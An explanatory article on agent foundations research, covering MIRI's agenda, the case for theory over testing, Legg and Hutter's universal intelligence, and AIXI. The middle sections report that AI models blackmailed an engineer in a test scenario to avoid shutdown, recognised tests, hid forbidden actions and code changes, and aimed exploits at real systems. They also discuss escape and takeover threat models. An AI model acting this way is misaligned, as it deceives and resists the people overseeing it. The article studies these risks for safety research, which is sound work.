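# Agent foundations: defining intelligence, agency and optimisation, and what such theory can tell us about advanced AI

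## What agent foundations research is and where it came from

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Its researchers look for exact definitions of words that people in AI use loosely, such as intelligence, agent, goal and optimisation. Then they try to prove theorems about every system that fits a definition, whatever its material or design. The field starts from a rough idea of an agent as a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in a way that one can describe as pursuing a goal. A chess program seems to fit this description and a rock doesn't, and a good definition should settle less clear cases, such as a thermostat.

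The name "agent foundations" goes back to an agenda that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published in 2014. The term covers several kinds of work. Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, notes that some researchers ask what an ideal agent should do, others ask which systems count as agents, and others look for designs that are safe or limited in principle. Not all of them hope to prove that some future AI is safe. Altair, for example, does not aim to do this and uses proofs to understand how systems behave.

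### The model case: Turing's definition of computation

People followed fixed procedures for calculating long before anyone could say exactly what counts as one. For most purposes this did no harm, because you can show that a procedure for some task exists by writing it down. But you can't show that no such procedure exists without knowing what counts as a procedure.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing defined a procedure as anything that a certain simple kind of machine can carry out. The machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table. For each internal state of the machine and each symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. No theorem proves that this definition is the right one, but mathematicians accept it (under the name of the Church–Turing thesis) largely because the rival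 definitions, beginning with Alonzo Church's, turned out to cover the same functions.

The definition makes it possible to prove things that intuition alone could not establish. The best-known result, in its modern form, is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that reads a program's text, asks H whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, running forever if H answers yes and stopping if H answers no. Now consider what happens when D is given its own text. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever; if H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The argument applies to every computer built since 1936.

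Agent foundations researchers would like a definition of agents with the same reach. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that once people had the right definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without going back to check against physical machines. Turing was trying to answer a question in logic, whether a mechanical method could decide every mathematical statement, so Altair isn't quite right to describe him as working towards better computers. The field's favourite precedent is therefore a definition that turned out to be useful to engineers, though it wasn't designed for them. One critic replied to Altair that computation may also be an unusually easy concept to make exact.

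### How the work proceeds

Researchers usually start by finding a place where a familiar concept leads to contradictory or useless answers. MIRI calls this deconfusion. In *Deconfusion*, Demski (2021) explains the term by quoting the institute's description of it as getting to where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give a good example, the concept of the best available action. The obvious way to find it is to work out what would happen if the agent took each action, then choose the action with the best result. This method can give two different answers because it doesn't define "what would happen if". Suppose the agent is a deterministic program playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better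 by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one holds the copy's move fixed and varies only the agent's, defecting is best. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which makes cooperating best. The problem is harder when the opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches the agent only 98% of the time.

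The second step is to propose a definition. For this game, Barász and colleagues defined a program, FairBot, that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The third step is to prove what follows from the definition. Levine (2026) recounts in *Math for AI Safety* that two FairBots cooperate, and that no opponent can exploit a FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, provided that the proof system proves only true facts about the programs. FairBot's choice depends on what the opponent does, not on how its code is written, so the problem with programming languages no longer arises. The general question of what "would happen" if a program did something it doesn't do remains open.

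Researchers also test a definition against examples before they trust it. Altair's list for agency and optimisation includes a ball rolling downhill, biological evolution, an ideal gas at equilibrium, and a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. The cap is a hard case because it confines the water to a small set of states, which sounds like optimisation, but hardly anyone wants to call it an optimiser. The method's weak point is turning an idea into a formula. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, an essay from 2013, warns that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering and much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". A correct proof doesn't prevent such omissions, because they happen before the proof begins.

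### The basic apparatus

Most of the theorems assume that an agent and an environment take turns. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions affect and its observations come from. At step t the agent receives an observation xₜ and chooses an action aₜ. The environment then changes, depending on the action and on chance, and the agent receives the next observation. The agent's history hₜ = (x₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, xₜ) is everything it has observed and done before choosing aₜ. A policy π(a | h) is a rule that gives the probability of each next action a after each history h.

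The agent usually doesn't know which environment it is in. It has a set of hypotheses, and its prior is the probability it gives each one before seeing any evidence. After each observation, it updates by Bayes's rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. A utility function gives every outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is if it takes that action.

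Take a delivery driver who must choose between a bridge and a ring road. The bridge is worth 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and the ring road is worth 6 either way. The driver's prior gives the bridge a probability of 0.5 of being open. The radio reports "clear" with probability 0.9 if the bridge is open and 0.3 if it is closed; otherwise it reports "delays". After "clear", the probability that the bridge is open is

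(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

| The driver has heard | Probability that the bridge is open | Expected utility of the bridge | Expected utility of the ring road | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | ring road |
| "clear" | 0.75 | 7.5 | 6 | bridge |
| "delays" | 0.125 | 1.25 | 6 | ring road |

So the best policy is to take the bridge after "clear" and the ring road after "delays". Its expected utility is 6.9, compared with 6 for always taking the ring road.

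Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best available policy would have achieved in the same environment. If the bridge is open, the best policy is to cross it, which gets 10. The driver's policy gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, a regret of 0.4. If the bridge is closed, the best policy gets 6 and the driver's policy gets 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, a regret of 1.8. Theorems about learning often concern what happens to regret over time. If the bridge stayed in the same condition for months and an independent report came each morning, the driver would learn from the reports whether it was open, and the average regret per day would fall towards zero.

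The example also relies on three common idealisations: one of the driver's two hypotheses is true (theorists call this realisability), computation is unlimited, and the driver stands outside the problem. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world, which makes the first two assumptions hard to keep. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback and sets out an alternative from theoretical neuroscience, active inference, in which the agent's goal is itself a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. For example, a creature that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The two approaches overlap a good deal, because taking the logarithm of the goal distribution turns it into a utility function on observations, but in active inference the agent also values gaining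 information directly.

### From MIRI's agenda to the end of its team

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call the alignment problem. Technical research became its main work a decade later. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant from MIRI says that a shift in thinking, from strategy research to technical research, came at the beginning of that year.

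The agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein followed on 23 December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced it as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and the institute later retitled it to include "agent foundations". Soares and Fallenstein posed three challenges: to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, to specify good goals formally, and to ensure the agent helps its programmers correct it, since early designs will contain mistakes. They thought testing was not enough where an error could be catastrophic, and wanted a formal account of why a system should be expected to behave well.

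Soares and Fallenstein explained their aim by comparing it with chess. They wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for that game. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that player, but programmers used the concepts of trees and backtracking to design real chess programs and understand why they worked.

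The first challenge gave them four of their six topics:

- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent can learn about a world that contains it.
- **Decision theory:** what makes an action the best one available, including in cases like the game against a copy.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to reason about consequences one hasn't worked out. Someone with the complete plans of an elaborate ball machine may still not know which chute the ball will come out of.
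- **Vingean reflection**, after the novelist Vernor Vinge: how an agent can come to trust a successor that is smarter than itself, and whose moves it therefore can't work out in advance.

The other two topics were corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown, and value learning. MIRI's page for the agenda lists a supporting paper for each of the six topics. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, although they thought it important, because many people already worked on it. They also favoured problems that they thought people could not safely hand over to an AI system.

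MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff had come to expect human-level AI sooner than before. MIRI began a second programme that involved much more programming and experiment, and published less of its work. Its *2017 in review* (2018) still describes agent foundations as "a major focus". Scott Garrabrant had by then regrouped the research under four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (trusting successors and other helpers) and subsystem alignment (keeping an agent's own parts from working against it). The same review grades MIRI's public progress from 1 to 5. Embedded world-models scored 5 for 2015, 5 for 2016 and 2 for 2017, while decision theory scored 3 every year. Because MIRI was grading its own work, the scores mostly reflect where its researchers felt they were making progress.

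The newer programme faltered first. *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares, by then executive director, as writing that the directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and picks out two pieces of agent foundations theory as the most interesting work MIRI had written up publicly that year. The theory team lasted until the end of June 2024, when Garrabrant and the others left to continue as independent researchers, according to MIRI's newsletter. The newsletter attributes the decision to rapid advances in AI and to Soares and Yudkowsky's growing pessimism that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough. Their pessimism was about timing, so it leaves open whether the theory was on the right track.

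### Who does the work in 2025 and 2026

Since then the field has been spread across several groups. Altair, who began as an independent researcher in 2022, works at Dovetail, a small group that does mathematical research on the nature of AI agents. Vanessa Kosoy, whose earlier work MIRI supported, leads a group that is developing a theory of agents from the mathematics of machine learning, centred on regret bounds. At Carnegie Mellon University, Vincent Conitzer's laboratory studies cooperation among AI agents. Levine cites a result by Conitzer, Cooper and Oesterheld on the equilibria that programs can reach when each simulates the other before acting. Newcomers can enter the field through MATS, an alignment research fellowship whose 2026 theory track has an agent foundations stream on when people can justifiably trust an AI system. The stream's mentor tells applicants that a candidate's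 fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill.

Mathematicians are the newest recruits, or at least the people recruiters most want. During 2026 AI systems began to prove results that would once have made a mathematician's career. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 essay by an academic mathematician, describes senior colleagues leaving for AI companies and others asking what they should do now. On 13 September 2026 Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, published a survey of AI safety problems they could work on. It is organised by mathematical field, so that a logician or a probabilist can turn straight to the relevant part, and each part ends with an open problem. Two of its four subject areas, on programs that read each other's code and on what an agent is, belong to agent foundations. The other two concern the inner workings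 and training of neural networks. A companion collection has more than 100 pages of further problems, which Levine generated with the AI models Claude and GPT.

The wider effort also has funding. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman as scientific director, has an initial US$10 million and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. It is not known how many of them will work on agent foundations. In the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter objected that many of the field's problems are either ill-defined or too hard to make progress on, and a working mathematician who had tried some of them agreed.

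### The questions

The main lines of research ask:

- What does it mean for one system to be more intelligent than another, across all the environments they might face?
- What separates optimisation from any other process that settles into a few states?
- When is a system an agent, and how could an observer tell what its goals are?
- Must a capable agent act as if it maximised a utility function?
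- If an agent succeeds at many different tasks, what does that reveal about its internal model of the world?
- How can an agent reason about a world that contains it and is larger than it is?
- How should a reasoner treat statements it has not yet proved, successors smarter than itself, and programs whose code it can read?
- Can anyone design an agent that accepts being shut down, without also giving it a reason to bring the shutdown about?

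## Why some researchers want theory instead of trial and error

Engineers usually learn what makes a machine safe by building it, seeing how it fails and fixing the fault. Many agent foundations researchers think this won't be enough for very capable AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some failures of a very capable AI would be permanent.
2. Developers run their tests on weaker systems, or in safer settings, than the ones that matter most.
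3. A capable system may behave differently when it can tell that it is in a test.
4. So confidence in such a system has to come partly from an understanding that holds outside the tested cases.

A permanent failure could happen if an AI copied itself onto computers its developers don't control, or gained enough power to stop anyone shutting it down. After a plane crash, investigators can study the wreckage and the manufacturer can change the design, but there might be nobody able to do the same after a failure like this. Altair isn't planning experiments on powerful agents, partly because they don't exist yet and creating one would be too dangerous to justify whatever people learned from it.

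The second premise would hold even if developers already had the finished system to test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls a situation a "dangerous input" if the AI could actually succeed in going rogue in it. A developer can give an AI fake passwords to a fake bank and watch what it does, but the only sure way to find out what it would do with real passwords is to give it real ones.

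There is some evidence for the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had also become very good at recognising tests, as Nanda (2025) recounts in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Even without plotting anything, a model that had merely learned to behave well in test-like situations would get the same score.

### What testing alone can show

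Suppose that the tests are realistic and the system can't recognise them. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, because any higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss it in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. If people then use the system a billion times, a failure rate at that bound would lead to about 300,000 failures.

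| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show whether it is. A system that fails once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 trials, but would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. That may be tolerable if a failure means a bad recipe, but not if a single failure could do permanent harm.

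Real tests also tend to break the assumptions behind the calculation. Suppose the 10,000 trials are really 20 scenarios with 500 variations each, and the system treats every variation of a scenario alike. The tests then amount to only 20 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 14%. Or suppose one use in 100,000 is of a kind missing from the tests, and the system always fails there. More testing would never reveal these failures, but a billion uses would produce 10,000 of them.

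Prior knowledge can improve on these numbers. In Bayesian terms, a good reason to expect a low failure rate acts like extra trials without failures. If that reason is equivalent to 990,000 such trials, then 10,000 real ones lower the bound to 3 in a million. Engineers similarly trust a new bridge after a few load tests because they already understand steel. Researchers would still have to develop that kind of understanding for AI.

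The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to estimate how likely rare failures are without waiting for them to happen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the method ARC hopes to develop. Researchers would track the structure that training adds to a model, use it to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behaviour, and then calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. They would then train the model to lower that probability. The method needs a description of the inputs the model will receive, so it should help more with rare failures than with situations nobody foresaw.

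### The rocket analogy

A further worry is that methods which work on today's systems will stop working on more capable ones. Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) illustrates this with a fictional conversation, set in a world where people have aeroplanes but haven't discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering along the way. Beth, who works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", replies that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't arrive there, and that steering fins may stop working high up. (They do, because there is no air for them to push against.)

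In the fictional dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she is alarmed that nobody in their world can solve the cannonball problem, because she thinks anyone who really knew how to reach the Moon would find it easy. We can solve it with Newton's laws, which also describe the Moon's path. A ball falls about 5 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 5 metres over about 8 kilometres, so a ball fired horizontally at about 8 kilometres per second keeps falling without getting closer to the ground.

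The cannonball stands for MIRI's work on simplified agents, including whether an agent can trust its successors. Beth doesn't expect a proof to make any launch certain. She wants to raise the chance of success from roughly 0% to something better, not from 99% to 100%. This is a fair answer to people who think MIRI wanted mathematical certainty about the physical world. However, it depends on current methods having almost no chance of success. We believe Beth about rockets because we already know the physics, but the dialogue doesn't establish the same for AI.

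The analogy also leaves out permanent failure. People in Beth's world could learn a lot by launching rockets and watching them miss, so they have a reason to want theory but not yet a reason to get everything right the first time. Theory alone also wouldn't get them to the Moon. Another essay, *an extended rocket alignment analogy*, points out that a Moon landing required solving many other problems, many of them at least as hard as the theory.

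### Why a nearly right definition might fail

*Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) starts with the problems that arise when people optimise hard for a proxy, a measurable goal used in place of the one they really want. In one story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made turned out tiny, useless ones. When planners rewarded total weight instead, it made heavy lumps of steel. Wentworth expects similar trouble if developers train a powerful AI to do whatever people label as good. The AI may learn to make things look good, or to pursue a goal that matches the labels in training but differs from them elsewhere, and in both cases the results look fine at first.

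Wentworth thinks an exactly right definition can avoid this, and gives an example from security. Engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, so they give the radio signal zero correlation with the internal one. But correlation only measures linear relationships. Suppose that the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the radio signal is Y = X². The correlation is zero, yet anyone who receives Y = 0 knows that X = 0.

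The engineers should have required zero mutual information, which is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

summed over all pairs of values that can occur. It is zero only if X and Y are independent. Here it is about 0.92 bits, so the design fails. If a design passes, no eavesdropper can learn anything about X from Y, however clever the method. Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name" and wants one for optimisation, goals, world models and other parts of agency.

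The example shows that some definitions hold up under any amount of pressure. But the guarantee covers only the channel the engineers thought about, and the same device might leak through its power consumption. Wentworth concedes that people can get good results without an exact definition. People used markets and reputation to solve the nail problem long before anyone had a rigorous theory of either. The one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, was secure before anyone could prove it. But Wentworth argues that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, because it is hard to tell which parts of a working system are essential.

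An AI's goals may not need to be exactly right. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) responds to an argument by Yudkowsky and Soares, saying that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, developers need to rule out certain kinds of behaviour in a certain range of situations, which is a smaller task than finding a goal that stays safe however strongly an AI optimises for it. How much smaller depends partly on when optimising a proxy stops serving the intended goal, which researchers have begun to study formally.

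### Learning from failure

Most technologies became safe through failure and repair, and one critic of Altair thinks theories improve in the same way. The critic argues that scientists succeeded because experiments exposed their mistakes, and that researchers can already test ideas about agency on humans and current AI models. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, the critic sees little reason to trust it about a future AI. Altair replies that current models don't yet show the phenomenon in question, and that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. That example also supports the critic, because the physicists had both a good theory and measurements from smaller piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain a chain reaction.

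Weaker AI models might serve the same purpose as the smaller piles. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can find failures while the damage is still limited, fix them, and use the improved model to help make the next one safe. So far, people have been able to recover from the failures. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that Anthropic's team has investigated why.

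But the same update gives a reason to doubt that testing will keep pace. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will see less of their models' reasoning just as mistakes become more serious. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones.

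### How far alignment training generalises

Fixing one model at a time works only if good behaviour carries over to situations the developers didn't train on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Anthropic had found that models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens (word fragments) of such data, to about 1%.

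Then they tried training on conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as the earlier 85 million, although the new data looked much less like the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training on near copies of the tests improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on audits like this, so most of the problem remained. The researchers call training on near copies risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect.

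Training has also generalised in other studies. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports fixes for ten known problems that also worked on a held-out benchmark and on larger models.

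Yet Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic researchers explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding code changes. Results can also depend on the model. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI finding that training on traits such as truthfulness improves behaviour on a range of other alignment tests. The replication succeeded with one open model but produced much weaker results with others, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

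These results suggest that trial and error can find training that generalises, but nobody can reliably predict which training will. When Kutasov and colleagues left out one step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. They don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. Their models also weren't capable enough for a failure like blackmail to be catastrophic, so the experiments can't show how models that capable would behave.

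### Whether the theory has to be about agents

One can accept these arguments for better understanding without wanting a theory of agents. ARC's method doesn't need a definition of agency, and neither does the framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Its developers have checked the framework on real training runs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now chooses problems where experiments can show whether it is making progress.

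Some researchers study agents in particular because the failures people most fear involve a system pursuing a goal against the people trying to correct it. Developers may also change how they build AI, and a theory of today's training methods might then no longer apply. A theorem about all agents would still apply to any new system that fits its definition of an agent.

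## Defining intelligence

A definition of intelligence that covers every system can't depend on abilities that only some systems have, such as language, eyesight or a talent for chess. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. Most of these definitions describe an individual who succeeds at something in an unpredictable environment. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then defined each part of the statement mathematically.

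### Success across all computable environments

Animal trainers can't explain a goal to a rat, so they reward the behaviour they want. Legg and Hutter also use rewards, because nobody can explain a goal to an arbitrary machine either. The agent receives a numerical reward with every observation, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each turn and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins the agent should always guess one, which is right half the time, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

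Which of two agents has done better can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per turn. Another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a deadline, Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward over all time can't exceed 1. An environment where speed matters gives most of its reward early. The value V(π, μ) of a policy π in an environment μ is its expected total reward there, a number between 0 and 1.

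Legg and Hutter take the "wide range" to be every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4 and continues with 58.

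Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" exact. The complexity K of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have a low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Programs have to run on something, so the definition also needs a reference machine, a universal computer that can imitate any other. The complexity K(μ) of an environment is the length of its shortest description on that machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, and the universal intelligence of an agent with policy π is

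Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

summed over all computable environments μ. A complex environment needn't be a difficult one. An intricate world that pays the full reward whatever the agent does has a high K and is very easy.

The score ranks simple agents in roughly the order one would hope. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. An agent that just keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation scores higher. It still fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for changing its action, so an agent that also remembers its previous moves scores higher still. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

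### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The score grew out of Hutter's earlier work on what the best possible agent would do with unlimited computation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes this agent, called AIXI. AIXI extends a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964.

Solomonoff's prior for a string is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with that string when its program is a sequence of random coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ), so strings that short programs can print get most of the probability. To predict the next symbol, one discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest, weighting each program by its probability.

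Solomonoff proved that this works for any source of data whose probabilities are computable. If μ is the true source, the expected squared errors in the predicted probability of the next bit add up to at most about 0.35 × K(μ), plus a constant, however long the data continue. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most about 350 plus the constant. Because the total is bounded, the expected errors must shrink towards zero.

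AIXI adds actions and rewards. On each turn it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be its environment, and keeps those that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given what it did.
2. It gives each remaining program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ).
3. For each policy it could follow from now on, it works out the total future reward under each program and averages the totals by weight.
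4. It takes the first action of the best policy, sees what happens and starts again.

Suppose AIXI has two buttons, has pressed the left one three times, and has received rewards of 1, 0 and 1. This rules out a 2-bit program in which the left button always gives 1, but fits two longer programs. In a 4-bit program, the left button gives 1 on odd turns and the right one gives 1 on even turns, with 0 otherwise. In a 7-bit program, the left button gives 1 on every turn except the second, and the right one always gives 0. Their weights are 1/16 and 1/128, so AIXI considers the 4-bit program eight times as likely. If only one turn remains, the expected reward is 8/9 for the right button and 1/9 for the left, so AIXI presses the right one. If more turns remain, AIXI also counts the later reward it could gain from what it learns, so it explores when it expects exploring to increase its total reward.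 *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents a variant that predicts how much reward will follow an action without modelling the environment.

Hutter expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other agent could learn significantly faster across all the problems that agents can learn. He stated this as a claim, without proof. He also gave an example that limits what universal optimality could mean. In one environment, choosing 0 on the first turn leads to full reward forever and choosing 1 leads to none. In another, the rewards are reversed. No agent can do well in both unless it knows in advance which one it is in.

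### How another reference machine can reverse a ranking

In an example with only two environments, the complexities are 2 and 5, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A gets 0.9 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, while agent B gets 0.5 and 1.0. On a different reference machine, the two complexities are swapped.

| Reference machine | K of the two environments | Score of agent A | Score of agent B | Higher score |
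|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 5 | 0.9/4 + 0.4/32 = 0.2375 | 0.5/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.15625 | A |
| Replacement | 5 and 2 | 0.9/32 + 0.4/4 = 0.128125 | 0.5/32 + 1.0/4 = 0.265625 | B |

The agents behave exactly as before, but B is now the more intelligent one.

The choice of reference machine can greatly change the weights in the formula for intelligence, though it hardly matters for many other purposes. One universal computer can imitate another by running an interpreter, so changing the machine alters K by at most the length of the interpreter. A few hundred bits make little difference to the complexity of a million-bit string. But K is an exponent in the formula for intelligence, so a difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of 8, as it does here, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but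 they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people used simple reference machines.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. On a suitable reference machine, this punishing environment has a very short program, so an AIXI built on that machine starts out thinking it very likely. As long as the agent keeps to the policy, it never finds out otherwise, because the punishing environment and the normal ones predict exactly the same observations.

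Suppose the punishing environment starts with 100 times the weight of all the normal ones together. The expected value of departing from the policy is then less than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It could predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly throughout its lifetime, while coin tosses would get half right. The reference machine doesn't have to be very strange, in the sense that it could simulate the original one with an interpreter of about 7 bits.

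Solomonoff's method doesn't have this problem because the next symbol arrives regardless of what it predicted. A bad reference machine causes some extra mistakes, but the predictions improve as more data arrive. AIXI, however, only observes the results of the actions it takes.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

By definition, AIXI gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built on one machine can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on another. They also proved that every computable policy, including doing nothing, gets very nearly the highest possible score on some machine.

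Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property. If a rival behaves differently from a given policy, some environment leads both to the first point where they differ, then rewards the given policy forever and the rival never. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more everyday reason not to expect much from Pareto optimality: you wouldn't want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because a specialised driving system starts out knowing far more about roads.

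Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's remaining optimality guarantees are all either trivial or dependent on the reference machine. They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and they don't show that AIXI would behave stupidly with an ordinary one. But nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried ranking universal machines by how easily they can imitate one another, but proved that this procedure doesn't produce a definite ranking. Requiring machines to have short interpreters for some standard machine would still leave the choice of standard open.

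*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter do need some unequal weighting, though, because the "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method beats any other if all problems count equally. When critics cited these theorems, Legg and Hutter replied that their definition doesn't count all problems equally. This is a good reply, but it makes the choice of weights more important.

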